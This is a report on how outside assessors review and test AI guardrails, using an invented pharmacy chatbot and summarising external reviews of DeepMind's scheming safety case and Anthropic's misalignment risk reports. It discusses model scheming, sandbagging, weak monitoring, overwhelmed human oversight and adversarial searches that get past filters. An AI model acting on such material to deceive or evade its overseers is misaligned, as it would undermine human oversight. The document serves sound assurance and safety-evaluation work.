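# Design Review and Behavioural Testing of AI Guardrails by External Assessors

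## What AI guardrails are and what an outside assessor can check

AI guardrails are the rules, filters and procedures that companies place around an AI model to prevent or limit harm. The model is a trained program that produces text, images or actions on a computer. Guardrails control what goes into the model, what it may do, what comes out, and who is told when something looks wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "safeguard" to mean much the same thing, defining it as any technical measure or process meant to keep an AI system from doing harm.

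Companies mostly check their own guardrails. An external assessor works outside both the developer, which built the model, and the deployer, which offers it to users. The assessor can check guardrails in two ways. In a design review, the assessor reads documents, code and settings, interviews staff, and judges whether the guardrails would work if people and software operated as described. In behavioural testing, the assessor gives inputs to the running system and records what the system and its guardrails do. A system that does well in one may still do poorly in the other.

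### Rules, filters and escalation procedures

A rule is a written instruction on what the system may do. The deployer can enforce it in software or give it to the model, usually in the system prompt. The system prompt is text that the model receives before every conversation. A filter is a program, often an AI model, that scores inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those above a threshold. An escalation procedure is the set of steps for getting a flagged event to a person who can act on it.

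This section and later ones use the invented example of a pharmacy chain with a chat assistant on its website. The chain rents the model from a developer and adds its own guardrails. The system prompt contains a rule against personal dosage advice, so the assistant may explain what a medicine is for but may not tell a particular person how much to take. An input filter scores each customer message from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to ask for such advice, and blocks any message that scores above 0.80. An output filter checks each reply before the customer sees it. When either filter blocks something, the software raises an alert that must reach a pharmacist within ten minutes.

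A question about Saturday opening hours might score 0.03. The input filter lets it through to the model, the output filter lets the reply through to the customer, and nobody at the chain needs to know. A parent's question about how many tablets to give a child of 19 kilos might score 0.91. The input filter stops that message before it reaches the model, the parent sees a fixed text with the pharmacy's telephone number, and the ten-minute period starts.

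Suppose a customer's message falls between these cases. He writes at length about a bad back, mentions that he took double his tablets yesterday, and wonders about tonight's dose. The input filter scores the message 0.74 and lets it pass. The model should then follow its instruction and decline to name a dose. If it drafts a number anyway, the output filter is the last automatic barrier. If that filter also misses the number, the customer gets dosage advice and no pharmacist is alerted, because the escalation procedure starts only when a filter blocks something.

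Findings about different parts of such an arrangement also go out of date at different speeds. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort the controls at AI developers into three levels. Refusals and classifiers (filters, in the terms used here) are at the model level; logging, monitoring and incident response are at the system level; escalation paths and the power to override are at the governance level. They expect findings about the model level to go out of date fastest, because both the models and the ways around their controls keep changing, and findings about governance to last longest. Their subject is audit by a company's own staff, but an outsider's findings would go out of date for the same reasons. At the pharmacy chain, a measurement of how many dosage questions get past the input filter could be out of date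 within weeks, while a finding about who has authority to change the 0.80 might hold for years.

### Design and operating effectiveness in financial auditing

Financial auditors were distinguishing between sound procedures and working ones long before chatbots existed. They assess each internal control, such as a requirement that a second manager approve large payments, both on its design and on whether it works in practice. *AS 2201* defines these two assessments. It is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of public companies in the United States.

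An auditor tests design effectiveness by determining whether the controls would meet the company's objectives, and would prevent or detect material errors and fraud, if people with the necessary authority and competence operated them as prescribed. The auditor tests operating effectiveness by determining whether a control actually operates as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. Because the design test assumes proper operation, a rule that requires a second manager to sign off on payments can pass it even if that manager signs everything unread.

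To test a control's design, auditors question staff, watch operations and inspect documents. They often combine these steps in a walkthrough, following a single transaction from its origin to the company's books with the same documents and computer systems that the staff use. A walkthrough is ordinarily enough to assess design. To test a control's operation, auditors also carry out the control again themselves, which is called re-performance. The PCAOB ranks these methods by how much evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most: questioning, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance. Questioning alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Tests over a longer period provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one.

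Two smaller points in the standard also apply to guardrails. It takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it is working. A control can also deviate occasionally and still count as effective, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. A single late alert at the pharmacy chain would therefore not be enough to conclude that the control is ineffective, though an assessor would want to know why it was late.

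Buyers of cloud software know the same distinction from SOC 2 reports, in which independent accountants report on a service provider's controls under professional standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date. A Type 2 report covers a period and contains an opinion on both design and operating effectiveness "throughout the specified period", along with the auditor's tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). Welsh (2022), in *SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC 3 Reports*, puts the usual period at twelve months and gives an example from his audit firm. For a Type 1 report, the auditors confirm that the company cut off access for one employee who has left. For a Type 2 report, they check a sample of the employees who left during the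 period against the ticketing system.

At the pharmacy chain, an assessor doing Type 1 work might establish that on 1 March the threshold was 0.80 and the rota named a pharmacist for every shift. An assessor doing Type 2 work might take forty alerts from the past year and compare the time of each block with when a pharmacist opened the alert.

Gomez and colleagues note that large AI developers already hold SOC 2 reports and certificates under ISO standards, but they found little evidence that outside assurance yet covers company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. The SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so a chain could earn a clean report on security and privacy without any auditor checking what its assistant tells people about tablets. The criteria are being revised, with comments open until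 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### How well the distinction fits AI guardrails

Design review closely resembles the test of design effectiveness. Both rely on documents, settings and interviews, and both judge whether the guardrails would work if operated as described. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI developers, says that documentation represents "intended designs rather than operational implementations" and that reviewers who never touch the system will not match dedicated testers at finding new ways past it. It also says that reviewers can catch gaps in reasoning that tests alone might miss. For example, someone reading the pharmacy chain's procedure could notice that an alert is sent only if a filter has blocked something, and ask what happens when no filter does.

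Behavioural testing matches the test of operating effectiveness only loosely, because a behavioural tester creates new events, whereas a Type 2 auditor samples records of events that would have happened without an audit.

The auditor's records come from real customers and staff, including the night shift and the week when two pharmacists were ill. But the auditor can sample only what the system recorded. The customer with the bad back scored 0.74 and set off no alert, so no sample from the alert log will include him. If the chain keeps whole conversations, the auditor could sample those instead, but would have to read many routine questions, such as those about opening hours, to find one about a double dose.

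A tester can write five hundred dosage questions, common and rare, and count how many get past the filters. This gives evidence about situations that may not have come up in a year of real traffic, but it covers only the wordings the tester thought of and the days on which the tests ran. Staff who know that a test is under way may also respond faster than usual, and a fast response on a Tuesday afternoon is weak evidence of how quickly they would respond on a Sunday night.

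Re-performance is the audit procedure closest to behavioural testing, but financial audit habits can mislead here too. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on an individual, as long as the company's general IT controls work. That makes sense for software that applies the same tax rate to every invoice. An AI filter is also automated, but a correct score on one phrasing of a question is poor evidence about the next phrasing, so the filter needs many more trials than an auditor would expect for an automated control.

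Neither method alone establishes what counts as good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are adequate for the risk. If the procedure allows ten minutes for an alert to reach a pharmacist and every alert arrives in nine, the chain complies. An adequacy review would also assess whether ten minutes is soon enough for someone who has taken a dangerous dose, and that judgment requires a clinician's knowledge as well as an auditor's.

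### Who the assessors are and what they get to see

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) reports that over 524 companies were selling some form of AI assurance in the United Kingdom, though independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market. The assessors relevant to guardrails are a mixed group, and what they can find out depends heavily on what they are allowed to see.

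Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release, and that developers fixed safety problems found in these tests. The American body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and belongs to the Commerce Department. Its independence is in some doubt because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had begun informally receiving reports from its officials. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot judge what a test under it involves.

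Among non-profits, METR and Apollo Research have run pilots with developers. Even the deeper arrangements were modest at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues report that they consisted of testing through the developer's interface, a limited set of internal documents, the model's intermediate reasoning, one staff interview, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and private assurances from the company on specific claims.

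Audit firms are used to working with documents, interviews and samples of records, and have less experience probing models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators know model behaviour and attack scenarios while assurance professionals know governance and controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She runs an audit firm that sells such work, but her argument holds regardless. The AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company are trying to combine the two skills in a new offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

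Outside assessment of product safety is older than AI. Underwriters Laboratories certifies consumer products against safety standards, and for high-risk products in the European Union an accredited body must both review the design and perform tests. In AI, specialised organisations such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan test whether safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Campaign groups usually have the least access. They can use the public product as any customer would and read what the company has published.

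| Access | What it would show at the pharmacy chain | Who usually gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | Replies with every guardrail in place, but no scores or alerts | Anyone, including campaign groups |
| Developer interface | The rented model's replies in bulk, without the chain's own filters | Government institutes, non-profits, test laboratories |
| Documents | The text of the rule, the reasons for choosing 0.80, the pharmacists' rota | Audit firms; some institutes and non-profits, in part |
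| Logs | Scores, blocks, and the times at which pharmacists opened alerts | Audit firms, usually as samples |
| Source code | Whether the software runs the output filter on every reply | Very few outsiders |

More privileged access does not always give a better view of guardrails. A tester on the developer's interface can send thousands of messages an hour and still learn nothing about the pharmacy chain's threshold, which sits in the chain's own software. Testing through an ordinary customer account is slow, but it covers the whole system, including that threshold. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that special treatment for the assessor would undermine a test of platform-wide controls, such as those that detect one person spreading a harmful task over several accounts. Assessors who test without special access need legal protection, since their work may break the product's terms of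 use.

Developers still grant most of this access at their discretion, under confidential contracts, and sometimes pay the assessor. The six companies behind the White House's AI accord have voluntarily pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Desai objects that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

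They also found that outsiders with privileged access had focused on models' capabilities and had assessed the safeguards around them much more rarely. Their proposal covers developers but not companies that only deploy someone else's model, such as the pharmacy chain. They argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

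## How a design review is carried out

A reviewer of the pharmacy assistant first has to decide which parts of the system to cover. The chain wrote the system prompt, chose the filters and drew up the pharmacists' rota, but it rents the model from a developer that is unlikely to show its files to a customer's assessor. One workable approach is to assume the model will sometimes misbehave and review only whether the chain's own guardrails would handle it. The reviewer should put that limit in writing, since readers could otherwise take a good result as a verdict on the model too.

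The reviewer then agrees with the parties in the chain on the claims under review, collects documents and settings, and lists the hazards. Next, the reviewer matches each hazard to the guardrails that should stop it and works out what happens when each guardrail fails. The reviewer then checks who is responsible for each step and writes the findings. In practice, reviewers return to earlier steps, because a settings file that arrives late can add a hazard to the list.

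### Claims and documents

Suppose the chain's website describes the assistant as safe for all customers, which no document could confirm or refute. A reviewer can more easily check a narrower claim, such as that the assistant does not tell an individual customer how much of a medicine to take and that a pharmacist sees every blocked request within ten minutes. The chain may object that no filter is perfect and ask to promise a low failure rate instead, which only testing could measure, but the narrower claim still makes clear what the two sides disagree about.

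Companies rarely supply claims in this form. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not normally make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the loss of human control over AI, a danger that nobody has settled how to measure. Dosage advice is much easier to define, so a pharmacy chain has less excuse for vague claims.

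The reviewer asks for everything that determines how the assistant behaves or who responds when it goes wrong. At the chain, that means the full system prompt, the settings of both filters, the alert procedure, the rota, the contract with the developer, past complaints, and any memo explaining why someone chose 0.80 over 0.70. The reviewer should get the settings as files exported from the software, because a slide describing them may be a year old and is weaker evidence.

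Auditors already have routines for this stage. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) cover companies that build models, but much of the advice also suits a deployer. To check whether a company develops its models securely, auditors interview the people in charge, read the policies, and confirm that these name an accountable official and require a review at least once a year. They also obtain an inventory of every model developed or modified during the period, and compare it with training logs and deployment records to check that it is complete. They then inspect the records for a sample of these models.

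Comparing the company's list with other records is easy to skip but often worthwhile, because companies omit systems by accident as well as on purpose. For example, the pharmacy chain might list one assistant while the developer's monthly bills show traffic from two. The second could be in the loyalty-card app, still running on last spring's system prompt.

After obtaining the documents, the reviewer can do a walkthrough, a method used in financial auditing. This involves following one customer message from the chat window to the reply, or to the pharmacist's screen, with the staff who run each stage.

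### Matching hazards to guardrails

It is better to list the hazards before looking at the filters, because a reviewer who starts from the filters will tend to think only of harms that filters catch. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how a system could cause harm and then compare the result with the developer's analysis. It also suggests that team members do this alone before discussing it, so that they do not absorb the developer's assumptions or one another's. At the pharmacy chain, a reviewer might spend a morning with two pharmacists and a folder of complaints before reading the chain's list of risks.

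The table below lists three hazards from such a morning against the chain's guardrails. The last row lists the software each guardrail needs to work.

| Hazard | Input filter | Rule in the system prompt | Output filter | Alert to a pharmacist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant tells a customer how much to take | Blocks requests that score above 0.80 | Instructs the model to decline | Blocks replies that give a personal dose | Goes out after a block |
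| A customer with a blocked question needs help quickly | Fixed text with a telephone number | Nothing | Same fixed text | Within ten minutes |
| A customer mentions an overdose but asks nothing about doses | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| *Software it needs* | Gateway | Gateway | Gateway | Gateway |

The row for overdoses is empty. A woman writes that she has swallowed a whole packet of painkillers and asks whether the shop sells anything for nausea. Because she has not asked for personal dosage advice, the input filter might score her message only 0.12, and the rule against dosage advice does not apply. The model may well urge her to call an ambulance because of how its developer trained it, but none of the chain's guardrails require this, and no pharmacist receives an alert. To close the gap, the chain would need a rule for overdoses and a second alert trigger that does not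 depend on a request for a dose.

The bottom row contains the other problem. Every message passes through a gateway, a program on the chain's server that adds the system prompt, runs both filters and sends the alerts. The reviewer finds a setting in the website's configuration file that sends the customer's message straight to the rented model if the gateway does not answer within three seconds. The web agency that built the site wanted to spare customers an error page. But a message sent this way bypasses all four protections: the model does not receive the rule, neither filter checks the message or the reply, and no alert is sent. A simple fix would be for the website to show the fixed text and the telephone number instead.

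A full row, for its part, establishes only that somebody intended those guardrails for that hazard.

### Tracing failures, finding owners and writing findings

The reviewer goes through the table again, assuming that each guardrail fails in turn. If a dosage question gets past both filters and the rule, the customer receives a dose and no alert goes out, as could have happened with the customer with the bad back. If an alert goes out but the pharmacist's phone is off, the customer still has the telephone number, and the reviewer checks whether the procedure names a second contact.

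The reviewer also asks what each pair of guardrails shares, such as a supplier, a server or a person on duty, because the same cause can defeat several guardrails at once. The gateway is one such cause. A shared AI model would be another, since two filters built on the same model are likely to misjudge the same sentences.

Each step also needs an owner with the authority to change it. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors should look for formal sign-off by leadership and a named person responsible for keeping policies up to date. At the pharmacy chain, the chief pharmacist owns the rota and the digital team owns the 0.80 threshold. No one owns the three-second setting, because the agency's contract ended last year and nobody at the chain knew the setting existed. Interviewing staff separately can reveal problems that none of them would have reported. For example, the chief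 pharmacist may believe that the digital team must ask her before raising the threshold, while the digital team has never heard of this requirement.

A useful finding includes the evidence, the consequence and who should act. A finding about the gateway might read: "The website's configuration file, supplied on 4 March, sends messages directly to the model whenever the gateway takes longer than three seconds, bypassing every guardrail. No one at the chain is responsible for this setting. The head of digital should take responsibility for it and replace the direct connection with the fixed text." This is specific enough that a chain could act on it the same afternoon, unlike a finding that its resilience needs improvement.

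Findings about a company's reasoning need a different layout. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) first summarises the company's case, then assesses whether the information is adequate and, separately, whether the analysis is rigorous. This separation is useful because a company can report its evidence honestly and still conclude too much from it. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

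### Claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case

Sometimes the developer has already written a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often set it out in three layers, with a main claim at the top, arguments that break it into smaller claims in the middle, and evidence for each smaller claim at the bottom.

The pharmacy chain could claim that the assistant never tells a customer what dose to take. Its argument might be that every reply passes through the output filter and that the filter detects doses. Its evidence would be the gateway's settings for the first point and the results of a test on past conversations for the second.

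Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. The three-second setting is a defeater for the first part, since some replies never pass through the filter. A reply such as "the same as you took last night" would be a defeater for the second, since it recommends a dose without containing a number. The chain can answer a defeater by changing the system, narrowing the claim, or explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. If it does none of these, the doubt and the claim both remain unresolved.

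A reviewer can go further and write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify using the system. This takes longer than listing objections, but it forces the reviewer to support the criticism with evidence as well.

### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried all of this on a published case. In 2025 Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model had no such aims, which would have been harder.

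The argument's first premise was that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Tests on proxy tasks then served as evidence that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. The conclusion follows if both claims hold, so a critic has to show either that severe harm does not require both abilities or that the tests do not establish that the model lacks one of them.

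The reviewers wanted to find out how useful an outside review of such a case is and how best to carry one out. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which is roughly four months of work for one person. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

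The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, modelled the system, and developed four routes by which a model used inside Google could cause severe harm. They also weighed the evidence, searched for counter-examples, and wrote three counter-cases. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, which they regard as a good way to counter the confirmation bias of people who have built a safety case.

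Many of the reviewers' findings concern basic definitions. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as exploratory research. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had limited the case to "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether this meant some of its own teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. An assessor of guardrails needs to settle this last point, because evidence about the model alone may not hold for the whole product.

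The reviewers' most direct challenge was to the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company. Barrett and colleagues responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses they put at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change went through a privileged channel and the usual checks failed, even though nobody was hiding anything.

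CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it was writing about deliberate sabotage, but if ordinary checks let through a disastrous mistake, they could presumably let through a deliberate change disguised as a mistake.

Two members of the team weighed the test results using confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One way to express this is the likelihood ratio, P(E | C) / P(E | not C), where C is the claim and E the evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model without stealth would fail a stealth test 95% of the time, and a model with stealth would fail it 50% of the time because the tasks suit it badly. The ratio is then 0.95 /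 0.5 = 1.9, so a failed test is only modest support for the claim that the model lacks stealth. The reviewers used verbal grades instead of point estimates in their main text because such probabilities are highly subjective and the tests overlap.

The two members found moderate support for the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The two members valued the discipline of the exercise but said its outputs were not directly useful.

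The first counter-case is a fuller version of this criticism of the tests. The second is a criticism of the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had not specified how this oversight would work in practice, AI systems can produce more than people can realistically check, and people who see too many alerts stop paying attention to them. The third is that product testing alone is never sufficient in aviation, nuclear power or medical devices, where regulators and engineers also expect evidence about how the organisation builds and runs the product.

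Barrett and colleagues concluded that even a limited outside review can raise issues that affect what a safety case means and whether it is defensible. They think outsiders raise a wider range of challenges and notice blind spots that internal teams have come to regard as normal. They were assessing their own work, and examples of changes that DeepMind made in response would strengthen the claim. They also applied the standards of a deployment decision to what may have been a research paper, and some of the documents they found missing may exist inside Google. But the published text clearly lacks definitions that a company would have to supply if it wanted to rely on the case. The reviewers add that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information before spending months on the rest.

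### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has had more contact with the company whose arguments it reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it, since the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

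The review of 20 October 2026 reached a similarly split verdict on a larger question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others cover how likely misalignment is, whether Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, and whether the company has considered enough ways things could go wrong. An appendix describes the guardrails on internal use, including automated after-the-fact monitoring, restricted environments for models, and classifiers that block actions.

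Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of that report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training (training meant to make models behave as intended).

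That is a good reason for calling the risk low, but it weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If Anthropic would have written much the same report about a more dangerous model, the report is weak evidence that this model is safe, however carefully the company compiled it.

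The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that an outsider with only the public version would have rated this guardrail too highly. The effect on the overall verdict was probably small, because that verdict did not depend much on monitoring. The difference will matter more once the models are capable enough that safety depends on monitoring.

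Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its feedback before publication led to minor changes in wording, clarity and method, but the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

### What a reader can find and what the developer supplies

Some faults are visible only to someone who reads the design. One is the missing overdose rule, since a tester with a list of dosage questions would have no reason to mention a whole packet of painkillers and then ask about nausea. Another is a contradiction between instructions. The pharmacy chain's system prompt might forbid personal dosage advice in its second paragraph but, in its ninth, tell the assistant to answer any question covered by the printed leaflet, which includes a table of doses by body weight. If the model followed the second paragraph in every test, the tester would not learn that the ninth existed.

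Testers cannot detect a missing owner from the assistant's replies. Rare events are also hard to trigger in testing. Five hundred questions on an ordinary day would not slow the gateway enough to set off the three-second rule, but a reviewer can find the rule by reading one line of a file.

The reviewer can do this only if the chain hands over the file. If the chain had supplied the system prompt and the filter settings but not the website's configuration, the table would have shown four sound guardrails and no shared weakness. This could happen without bad faith, since the employee who collected the documents might not have thought of a website setting as part of the AI.

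Wider access reduces this dependence. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of risk analyses. Jurkovic and colleagues took on their review before that announcement and did not have such access.

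METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers, however, saw little of the material behind that judgment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR is better placed to be impartial, though readers still cannot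 check its reasoning against the redacted evidence.

When a developer has to keep evidence confidential, Barrett and colleagues suggest that it disclose that the evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. As a reviewer, METR similarly published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reviewer at the pharmacy chain could attach a list of every document requested, with the date each arrived and a note of any that never came.

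## How behavioural testing is carried out

A behavioural tester, like a design reviewer, starts from a claim, such as the pharmacy chain's claim that its assistant gives no personal dosage advice. The tester chooses how to reach the system, gathers inputs, sends each one several times, and has people or another AI model score the replies. After checking that the scorers agree, the tester reports how often the assistant failed and how uncertain that figure is. Choices at any of these steps can change the result a lot, even if the chain doesn't change its guardrails.

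### Choosing the surface

The surface is the route by which a tester's messages reach the system. Only the website sends them through all of the chain's guardrails. The developer interface (API) is faster but sends them straight to the rented model. The chain could also build a private copy of the whole system for the tester, provided someone checks that the copy has the same settings. If the tester uses the live website, the chain and the tester need to agree where alerts will go, because otherwise a pharmacist may spend time answering test messages.

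In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' answers differ between the chat website and the developer interface. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both. They ran every question five times, each time in a fresh browser profile with memory and personalisation off. They submitted each question to the two interfaces within seconds of each other, so that a model update was unlikely to explain a difference.

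Chatbots scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interfaces than through the websites, but some gaps were far larger. On a test of whether a chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story of a quarrel, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower through the website. Wang and colleagues then added publicly circulated copies of the hidden system prompts to the developer interface to see whether they would reproduce the website's behaviour. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the companies ran the same model behind both surfaces, so some of the gap may come from different models. The cause hardly matters to someone assessing a product, because customers get the website's behaviour either way.

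Either the developer interface or the chat interface can produce the higher score, so a tester also cannot correct for the difference by subtracting a few points. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the developer interface and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro, tested in a later round, scored 15.0 through the developer interface and 35.7 on the web. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the developer interface. The differences were smaller for ChatGPT-5, which behaved worse in the chat interface.

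Companies and testers have argued for years about which surface to test, such as a developer interface or a public chatbot. In 2024 a group of testers put election questions to several models through developer interfaces. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the chatbots. A majority of the expert raters judged about half the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* Meta objected that its model Llama 2 was meant for developers and that the public would not ask it about elections. The testers replied in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) that easily accessible chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe used Llama 2. Both points were fair, but an answer from Llama 2 alone could not show what Poe users saw.

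The time a test takes often determines whether assessors run it on the live website or on a private copy. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours to the websites. At that pace, sending 500 questions five times each would take about 50 hours. A reasonable compromise for the pharmacy chain would be to run most of the test on a private copy, repeat a random part of it on the live website, and report the two rates separately.

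### Representative inputs and adversarial searches

A failure rate applies only to the kind of inputs that produced it. To estimate how often real customers get a dose in reply, a tester needs messages like the ones they send. The best source is the chain's own logs. The tester could draw 300 dosage questions at random from the past three months, remove the names and keep the spelling mistakes. Without logs, the tester has to guess what customers would write, and professional test writers tend to write tidier questions than customers do.

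Testers who guess what users ask can also miss whole kinds of question. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register. People asking about lower-profile contests, such as judicial races, were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. An outsider without access to those conversations could easily have written a test that contained only requests for information.

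Single questions may miss problems that develop over a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test of nine chatbots on mental health in which an AI model played the user. The researchers gave the model a profile combining a vulnerability with an intention, and let it talk to each chatbot for up to ten turns. The same method could simulate a customer who mentions a bad back in the first message and a double dose in the fourth. Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, so a pharmacist should read some of the conversations before anyone counts the failures.

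The inputs should also include harmless messages, because an assistant that blocked everything would get a perfect score on dosage questions. Tests of commercial content filters, such as *Lost in Moderation* (2025), therefore check for both hateful messages that a filter misses and acceptable ones that it wrongly blocks.

In an adversarial search, by contrast, the tester tries to make the guardrails fail and uses what each attempt reveals to choose the next. Suppose the assistant gives a dose in response to 6 of the 300 questions from the logs, or 2%. A specialist team then makes 200 attempts to get a dose and succeeds 50 times, or 25%. It would be wrong to tell the chain's board that a quarter of dosage questions get past the guardrails, because the 25% depends on how skilled the team was, when it stopped, and whether it counted ten versions of one successful message as ten successes. By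 repeating what worked, the team could have raised the figure to nearly 100% without learning anything new about the assistant.

The 2% figure is also a poor guide to what a determined person could do, because someone who wants a dose will choose their questions and keep trying after the assistant declines. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A person who learns from refusals would probably do better.

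An adversarial search can establish that a weakness exists and that a given amount of effort was enough to find it. A useful report of the search lists the hours spent, the team's skills and access, the number of distinct weaknesses found and the severity of each. If the team finds nothing, the result shows only that those people failed in that time. This is stronger evidence that the guardrails are robust if the team was skilled and had a month than if it had an afternoon.

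### Repeating runs and scoring replies

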